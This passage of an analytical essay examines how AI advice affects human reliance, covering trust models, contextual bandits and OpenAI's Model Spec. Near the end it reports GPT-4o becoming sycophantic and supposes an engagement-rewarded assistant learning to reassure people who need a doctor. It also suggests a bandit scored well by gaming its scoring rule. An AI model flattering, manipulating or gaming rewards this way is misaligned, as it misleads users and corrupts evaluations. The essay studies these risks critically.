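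The same method works for RAIR and RSR, where it matters more because each is calculated from only some of the cases. Among 20 recommendations, there might be three in which the radiologist was first right and the tool wrong. If she kept her answer all three times, her raw RSR is 100%, but three cases are too few to make that figure reliable. The model can also include context by letting the average depend on recorded features. The estimate for a hospital where the head of department sees every dismissed flag then draws mostly on data from similar hospitals. Cases also vary in difficulty, and a hard scan makes errors more likely for everyone who reads it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore groups both cases and people within datasets when it compares ways of combining human and AI judgments.

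Yu and colleagues used a version of this method for individual radiologists, pulling each one's estimated gain from AI towards the group average, but large differences remained. On a scale from 0 to 100, the half who benefited more reduced their average error by 0.47 points, while the other half's error grew by 0.36. Splitting people by their results guarantees some gap, so these figures show how well an ideal predictor could do. Predictions based on years of experience, specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did little to identify who would gain more, and the two predicted groups improved by 0.09 and 0.07 points.

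The margins of error on those two figures are about 0.3 points, so a moderate difference is still possible. All the participants were radiologists, so we can learn little from the result about how radiologists differ from patients. But the result is a reason not to build a model of context from personnel records just because they are available.

### Inferring trust from behaviour

Hidden-state models treat trust as something researchers cannot see but can infer from what people do. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use a hidden Markov model, in which a person is always in one of a few trust states and her next state depends on her current one. The model has three parts. One gives the chance of starting in each state, based on the person's background and first task. The other two are

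$$P(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, x_t, e_{t-1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(\text{accept} \mid z_t, x_t, e_{t-1}),$$

where $z_t$ is the trust state at task $t$, $x_t$ is the context, including the stakes, and $e_{t-1}$ is the feedback from the previous task. The left expression describes how trust changes, and the right one how trust turns into reliance.

A simplified example with two states shows how the inference works. Suppose a radiologist accepts 90% of an AI's flags when her trust is high and 40% when it is low, and she is equally likely to be in either state. The chance that she accepts the next flag is 65%. If she rejects it, the chance that her trust is high falls from 50% to about 14%, because rejection is six times as likely when trust is low (60% against 10%). If her trust has a 90% chance of staying in the same state from one flag to the next, the chance that it is high at the following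 flag is about 21%, and the chance that she accepts that flag is about 51%.

Li and colleagues tested their model on 245 online workers, who judged whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right about 15 of them. A correct answer earned 10 points, and a wrong one lost either 5 or 20, depending on the group. Workers learned after each judgment whether they had been right. The model fitted best with three trust states, and it predicted reliance better than several alternatives, including one based on weighing costs and benefits.

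Removing feedback from the model hurt its predictions more than removing context did. High stakes mostly made trust a little more stable, raising the chance of staying in the same state by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. But "context" here meant only the size of the penalty and the details of the person whose income the worker was judging. The task involved no colleagues, lawyers or patients, and feedback was immediate and unambiguous. In a hospital, where feedback is scarce, context could easily matter more than feedback.

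Calling the hidden states "trust" is also an interpretation. The researchers ranked the states by how often people in them accepted advice, so a state labeled low trust might reflect boredom or unusual care. *When To Seek Help* (2024) uses a similar model, with high and low trust, for people supervising a robot, and the same caution applies. Asking participants about their trust every few tasks would show whether the label fits.

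### Predicting a setting the model has not seen

Li and colleagues fitted their model to four fifths of the workers and tested its predictions on the rest. This shows that the model works for new people doing the same task under the same conditions, but not whether a model fitted to online workers could predict radiologists' reliance. A model of context has to be tested across settings, by fitting it to all settings but one and predicting reliance in the one left out.

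*REVELIO* (2025) shows how much the two tests can differ, although it estimates mental workload rather than reliance, using eye movements and bodily signals. Its accuracy measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model ranks a random moment of high workload above a random moment of low workload, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers left out a memory task or either of two video games, the score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. When they left out driving, it fell by 0.47 or 0.48, which is enough to reduce a nearly perfect score to the level of guessing. Adding more kinds of training data did not generally help.

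For reliance, researchers might fit the rule to data from hospitals, courts and offices, then predict how often phone users will follow advice. They would have to record the stakes, visibility and feedback in the new setting before looking at anyone's behaviour there. Otherwise, they could adjust those values until the model fitted. To show that the model captures something about context, its prediction must also be more accurate than the average across the other settings. For example, if phone users follow 70% of advice and that average is 50%, a prediction of 62% would pass this test.

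### Is context a list of variables?

All of this assumes that researchers can write context down. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) represents it as a row of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_j$. Dourish (2004) argues in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* that this is a mistake. He was writing about software that senses its surroundings, such as an electronic tour guide, but his argument applies equally to a model of reliance.

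Dourish rejects four assumptions behind such systems: that context is information, that designers can specify in advance what belongs to it, that the relevant features stay the same from one occasion to the next, and that context is separate from the activity within it. He argues that whether something is context depends on its relevance to a particular activity, and that people settle what is relevant as they go along. Two people chatting in a café may ignore where they are until one remarks that it is too public, and then the location becomes the subject of the conversation. He concludes that people produce context together, and that a list of features drawn up beforehand does not describe it.

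Modellers can accept most of this. A model's variables only need to improve its predictions of behaviour. They don't have to capture all of context or mean the same thing on every occasion. Modellers can test for this improvement by fitting the model without one setting, then checking whether the variables help predict behaviour there. If visibility lowers reliance on average, including it in the model is useful even though a radiologist will sometimes forget that anyone is watching.

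Dourish's claim that context and activity are inseparable is a more serious problem for a model. Suppose the model includes whether a colleague also looked at the scan. If the radiologist asked him to look because she was unsure about a flag, her doubt produced the "context", and treating his presence as a cause of her decision gets the causation backwards. Randomly assigning second readers would avoid this error, but relying on a log of ordinary work would not. Dourish also stresses that practice evolves, so even a good estimate will go out of date. His objection rules out a complete and permanent list of context variables, though not a useful one, and it is a good reason to watch people work before choosing the variables.

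### Can a model move between places?

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* about software meant to make fair decisions, but the problem they call the portability trap applies to any model used outside the setting it was built for. To work well in one place, a model has to rely on assumptions about the people and institutions there. Those assumptions can fail elsewhere, even in another court in the same country, so fitting a model more closely to one place makes it less portable.

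They illustrate this with light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for use in West Africa. The equipment failed because the engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

Selbst and colleagues argue that statistical techniques for adapting a model to new data are too crude, because they represent a change of context only as a shift in the distribution of features and outcomes. A reliance model could have this problem if two hospitals both circulated each radiologist's rate of agreement with the AI. The recorded variable would be the same in both, but $\lambda$ could be positive in one and negative in the other.

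A hierarchical model partly addresses this problem, because it gives each hospital its own value of $\lambda$ and assumes that those values differ. With enough local data, its estimates would show the change of sign. Before then, it would pull the unusual hospital's estimate towards the others and could be wrong despite narrow margins of error, so a model in a new place should start with wide margins.

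Selbst and colleagues also give a reason to model reliance. They point out that a guarantee about the fairness of a risk score means little if judges follow the score only some of the time, so the analysis must include the judge's decisions. They advise including at least one social element in a model as well as a technical one. Leaving out how judges use a score amounts to assuming that they all follow it.

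### Is reliance the right thing to predict?

A model could predict reliance perfectly and still miss other important effects of AI advice. In their position paper *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that research on medical AI pays too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They give four reasons. Clinicians often use part of a recommendation rather than accepting or rejecting it whole. Experiments often give the AI a different job from the one it will have on the ward. The AI's task is usually only a fraction of what the clinician is trying to do, so a wrong diagnosis may still prompt a test that helps the patient. Clinicians also find unplanned uses for AI, such as explaining a decision to a patient. They conclude that results for an AI that acts as an assistant may not hold for one that acts as an alarm.

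Sivaraman and colleagues still see a use for measures of reliance, and part of the problem comes from using a crude one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often a person follows an AI from how well they choose when to follow it, and compares their results with the best possible with the same information.

Suppose there are 100 disagreements, half on clear images, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and half on blurred ones, where it is right 40% of the time. Someone who follows the AI only on clear images gets 40 + 30 = 70 right answers, and someone who always follows it gets 60. Someone who follows it on a random half of each kind gets only 50, but follows it 50 times, the same number as the person who gets 70. Measuring only how often people follow the AI would therefore rate the least accurate of the three as ideal.

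In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Based on the paper's figures, they rejected about 28% of its right advice and 39% of its wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. The different displays changed how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they distinguished right advice from wrong.

Better scoring answers some but not all of Sivaraman's objections. Researchers can follow a case to its end and record whether the patient got the right treatment, which gives credit for a useful test after a wrong diagnosis. They can measure partial use of numerical advice with the weight of advice. Conversations are much harder to score. A model of reliance would show no effect of the advice if the man with the headache rejected everything his assistant suggested, even if he learned from its questions that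 he should tell his doctor how suddenly the pain began.

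## How an AI system can adapt to role and setting

An AI system with a rough estimate of the user's role and setting could adjust its advice so that the user relies on it more appropriately. The radiologist's tool and the man's phone assistant could then behave quite differently even if the same model runs both.

### Four ways to adapt

The mildest change is in how the system expresses doubt. A specialist's tool might show a probability, while a phone assistant might explain what would make a headache dangerous. The wording also has to suit the language, since people discount hedges more in Japanese than in English. Expressing doubt more clearly may not be enough, though. Henrique and Santos cite a 2020 experiment in which showing the AI's confidence in each answer helped people match their trust to the AI's ability but did not improve their decisions.

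The system could also ask for the user's own judgement before giving advice, as when a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's flags. The man with the headache is less able to judge his own case, so asking him how suddenly the pain began would help him more.

The system can also recommend a check, such as a second reader or a call to a pharmacist, but this only helps if the user has access to one. In a workplace, letting colleagues see these checks might also encourage them to do the same.

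Finally, the system could withhold its recommendation. Suppose that in every 100 scans with faint nodules, the radiologist is first wrong and the tool right on 5, and she is first right and the tool wrong on 15. If she accepts the tool's correction 60% of the time (a RAIR of 0.6) and keeps her own correct reading 70% of the time (an RSR of 0.7), showing the advice corrects 0.6 × 5 = 3 readings and introduces 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 errors, so the tool should withhold its advice on faint nodules. A colleague with the same RAIR and an RSR of 0.9 would make only 1.5 new errors and should see the advice. The tool must show when it is withholding a recommendation, or the radiologist will take the missing advice as an all-clear.

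Henrique and Santos describe a 2023 experiment by Noti and Chen that used this idea. People estimated the risk that released defendants would break the terms of their release, and an algorithm showed them advice only when it predicted that the advice would help. This improved their performance. However, the method needs access to the system that produces the advice, and a hospital that bought its tool may not have that access.

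Chen and colleagues point out that when an AI expresses uncertainty or asks for clarification, it can improve work in the long run even if people like it less at the time. They therefore argue that developers should train and judge an AI on whole sequences of interaction instead of single answers.

### Learning whose opinion to trust

To choose well between these responses, a system has to learn whose judgement is better in which cases. Henrique and Santos propose using a contextual bandit to learn this. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to learn by playing which one pays best. In the contextual version, the gambler gets some information before each pull, and the best machine depends on that information.

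The algorithm takes as input the details of the case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the joint answer they are about to give. It then chooses the answer with the highest estimated reward and labels each opinion "trust" if it matches that answer or "distrust" if it doesn't. Once the outcome is known, the algorithm receives a reward, such as one point for a right answer, and updates its estimates.

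One version, LinUCB, gives each possible answer $o$ the score

$$\theta_o^\top x + \sqrt{x^\top A_o^{-1} x},$$

where $x$ is the list of everything the algorithm has observed. The first term is the predicted reward, which multiplies each observation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The second is a bonus for uncertainty. The matrix $A_o$ summarises the cases in which the algorithm has already chosen that answer, and the bonus is large when few of them resemble the present one.

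Suppose "tumour" has a predicted reward of 0.70 and a bonus of 0.05, while "clear" has 0.60 and 0.20. The algorithm chooses "clear", by 0.80 to 0.75, partly to find out whether that answer is right. This is harmless in a replay of old data, but a hospital using the algorithm might send a patient home with a tumour, so it would want to switch the bonus off.

Henrique and Santos tested three such algorithms on records from earlier experiments. In one, people predicted whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Another was Noti and Chen's experiment on defendants, and in the third, 21 endoscopists diagnosed growths in the bowel from videos. These are the results converted to averages, using the best algorithm for each task and, for defendants, the group that always saw the advice after a first guess:

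| Task | People with AI | AI alone | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, answers right | 64% | 70% | 96% |
| Bowel growths, answers right | 85% | 87% | 96% |
| Defendants, points out of 100 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 67.7 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 10 to 38%, apparently over the AI alone. The gains over people using AI are larger. But there are good reasons to doubt that the algorithms learned much about trust.

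A different algorithm performed best on each task, and the one that did best on the defendant task got only 40% of the speed-dating answers right. A hospital would have to know in advance which algorithm to use. Henrique and Santos recommend first testing the algorithms on earlier or simulated data.

The algorithms also processed the same cases repeatedly. The endoscopists made 8,619 diagnoses of 504 growths, or about 17 per growth. In the speed-dating data, the AI was right in exactly 70% of trials in each of three groups, which suggests that the groups judged the same profiles. An algorithm that has already learned the answer for a profile can reuse that answer when the profile reappears. A radiologist's tool mostly processes new scans, so a fairer test would keep some cases out of the learning data.

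The result for defendants has a different problem, which is that the scoring can reward an estimate of 0% more than an honest one. An estimate earned 100 points minus its distance from the outcome, which was 0 for a defendant who complied and 100 for one who didn't. If a defendant's risk is 30%, an honest estimate earns an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 points, but an estimate of 0% earns 70. The winning algorithm got exactly the same total in all 100 runs, although the order of the cases changed each time. That is what we would expect if it gave every defendant the same estimate, such as 0%, and a judge couldn't learn from that when to trust a risk score.

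No live users took part, and Henrique and Santos acknowledge that the method assumes accurate feedback immediately after each decision. Even if the method worked perfectly, a "trust" label would be another piece of AI advice, and the radiologist would have to decide whether to rely on it.

### What developers' rules say about context

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. In OpenAI (2025), fixed rules come first, followed by OpenAI rules that can vary by product or by user characteristics such as age. Instructions from the developer who builds an app on the model come next, then the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which a model can set aside because of contextual cues alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy essentially unchanged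 in the October 2026 revision.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the revision was made because models need good judgement in situations that instructions don't address. A new part, "Consider context carefully", covers memories, earlier conversations and files. According to the German technology site KIberblick's article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should not use context "merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, misread or meant for a different audience. It should also distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and must never let an inferred preference override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear, sensitive or costly, it should state its assumption or ask.

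Under these rules, a user who writes "I'm a nurse" has stated her role, while a model that concludes this from her use of "PRN" has inferred it. A hospital's instruction that all users of its tool are clinicians would outrank any preference the model inferred from the conversation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that models should follow relevant professional norms and should not adopt a perspective just because they think the user wants to hear it.

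Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude emphasizes character and virtue, which Mowshowitz contrasts with OpenAI's rules of action. An approach based on character probably copes better with unforeseen cases, but outsiders can test a rule more easily.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give no guidance on hard cases. This seems to be true of an example KIberblick describes, in which an AI that pays bills automatically should ask before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. Few people would disagree with that, and it doesn't help much when a stranger claims to be a nurse.

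OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In its own tests, its later GPT-5 models, which are no longer its newest, had an overall compliance rate in the mid-to-high 80s per cent.

### One question in two places

If someone asks for the maximum dose of paracetamol, the answer for most adults is 4 grams in 24 hours, both in a hospital and at home. The rest of the reply should differ between the two settings.

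Suppose a nurse uses a hospital tool to ask about the paracetamol limit for a patient whose record is open. The tool can give the limit, point out that the patient weighs only 41 kilograms and may need less, and add that the patient had a tablet containing paracetamol at eight o'clock. If the record has no recent weight, the tool should withhold a figure for this patient and ask the nurse to weigh her. It should not ask the nurse to estimate the limit first, because that would waste her time when she wants to look it up. A pharmacist may also check the prescription.

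Someone using a phone app can follow the same limit more easily if it is given as eight 500-milligram tablets. The reply should warn that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, and suggest that users ask a pharmacist if they are very light, have liver disease or drink heavily. It should also tell anyone who has already taken more than the limit to get urgent help, even if they feel well, because liver damage can begin before symptoms do. The assistant should express little doubt about the limit itself, but more doubt about whether it applies to the user.

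The 2025 Spec supports this approach. For risky activities, it tells models to consider the danger and the skill a user needs to manage it. In one example, a user asks about a chainsaw, and the model assumes they are a beginner because the subject has never come up before. In another, about chopping vegetables, only telling the user to consult a professional counts as a failure to help.

If the phone user adds "I'm a nurse", the assistant could give the dose by body weight and leave out the tablet arithmetic. It should keep the warning about cold remedies, because a nurse can skip it in two seconds. Researchers could test real systems by sending this question many times, with and without the nurse claim, in both settings, and counting how often the warning is missing. The test of ChatGPT Health similarly varied whether relatives played down the symptoms.

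### Roles that nobody can check

A user who types "I'm a nurse" may not be one. The 2025 Spec says that in apps built by other developers, a model cannot even tell whether there is a user separate from the developer.

The best reply is that the proof required can depend on the harm a false claim would do. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the claim is true, $G$ the gain from giving a real professional the specialist answer, and $H$ the harm from giving it to someone else. The specialist answer is better on average if

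$$\rho > \frac{H}{G + H}.$$

With $G = 1$ and $H = 0.1$, as might be true of the paracetamol limit, a 9% chance is enough. For converting a patient from one strong opioid to another, $H$ might be 9, and the system would need to be 90% sure. A hospital login could provide that certainty, but a typed claim probably couldn't, especially because people have more reason to lie when the information is dangerous. This rule will sometimes frustrate a real nurse using her own phone.

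### Guessing at culture

A system that infers a user's culture from a name or location will often be wrong about the person, because people within a country differ widely. It might give a Japanese user vague, apologetic advice she did not want, and she may not realise that other people get plainer answers.

The system can avoid most of this if it relies on her language and her experience with AI instead, and asks how direct she would like it to be. Under the 2025 Spec, personalisation and localisation in OpenAI's own consumer products also cannot override anything above guideline level, so a guess about culture could change the tone of a warning but not remove a safety rule.

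The new Spec does less to help a user notice that the model has guessed something about her. According to KIberblick, models must answer fully and accurately if users ask how they used context. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, models should work the information in "silently or naturally" when possible, and a user who sees no sign of a guess has no reason to ask about it. A visible setting that she could change would be safer for guesses as uncertain as those about culture.

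### Who gains from more trust

A system that can adjust how much people rely on it could do so for its maker's benefit. A contextual bandit, for example, learns to maximize whatever reward its designers choose. Suppose a company rewards its assistant when users come back the next day, and 80% return after a reassuring answer but only 60% after advice to see a doctor. The algorithm would learn to reassure people, and with enough context it would learn which people are easiest to reassure.

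OpenAI's published principles rule out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Under the new Spec, a model can help a user reflect, for example before he sends an angry email, but should not treat its prediction of what he will eventually decide as his decision. OpenAI says the Spec also includes commitments about training intent that go beyond directly measurable behaviour, so outsiders can't confirm them just by testing the model.

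Rules against this kind of problem have also failed to prevent it. *SpecEval* (2025), which examines how well models follow their developers' published rules, notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited sycophancy. OpenAI linked the problem to changes meant to make better use of user feedback, so it could arise without any intent to exploit users.

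The best reply to this objection is to let someone else choose the reward and check the results. A hospital could reward its tool for correct final diagnoses and have outside researchers measure RAIR and RSR with the adaptation on and off. If RAIR rose but RSR fell, the hospital should check whether correct readings had increased overall before keeping the feature. Users of a phone assistant have no such institution acting for them, so a regulator or an independent laboratory would have to run the test, and the company would have to let users switch the adaptation off.
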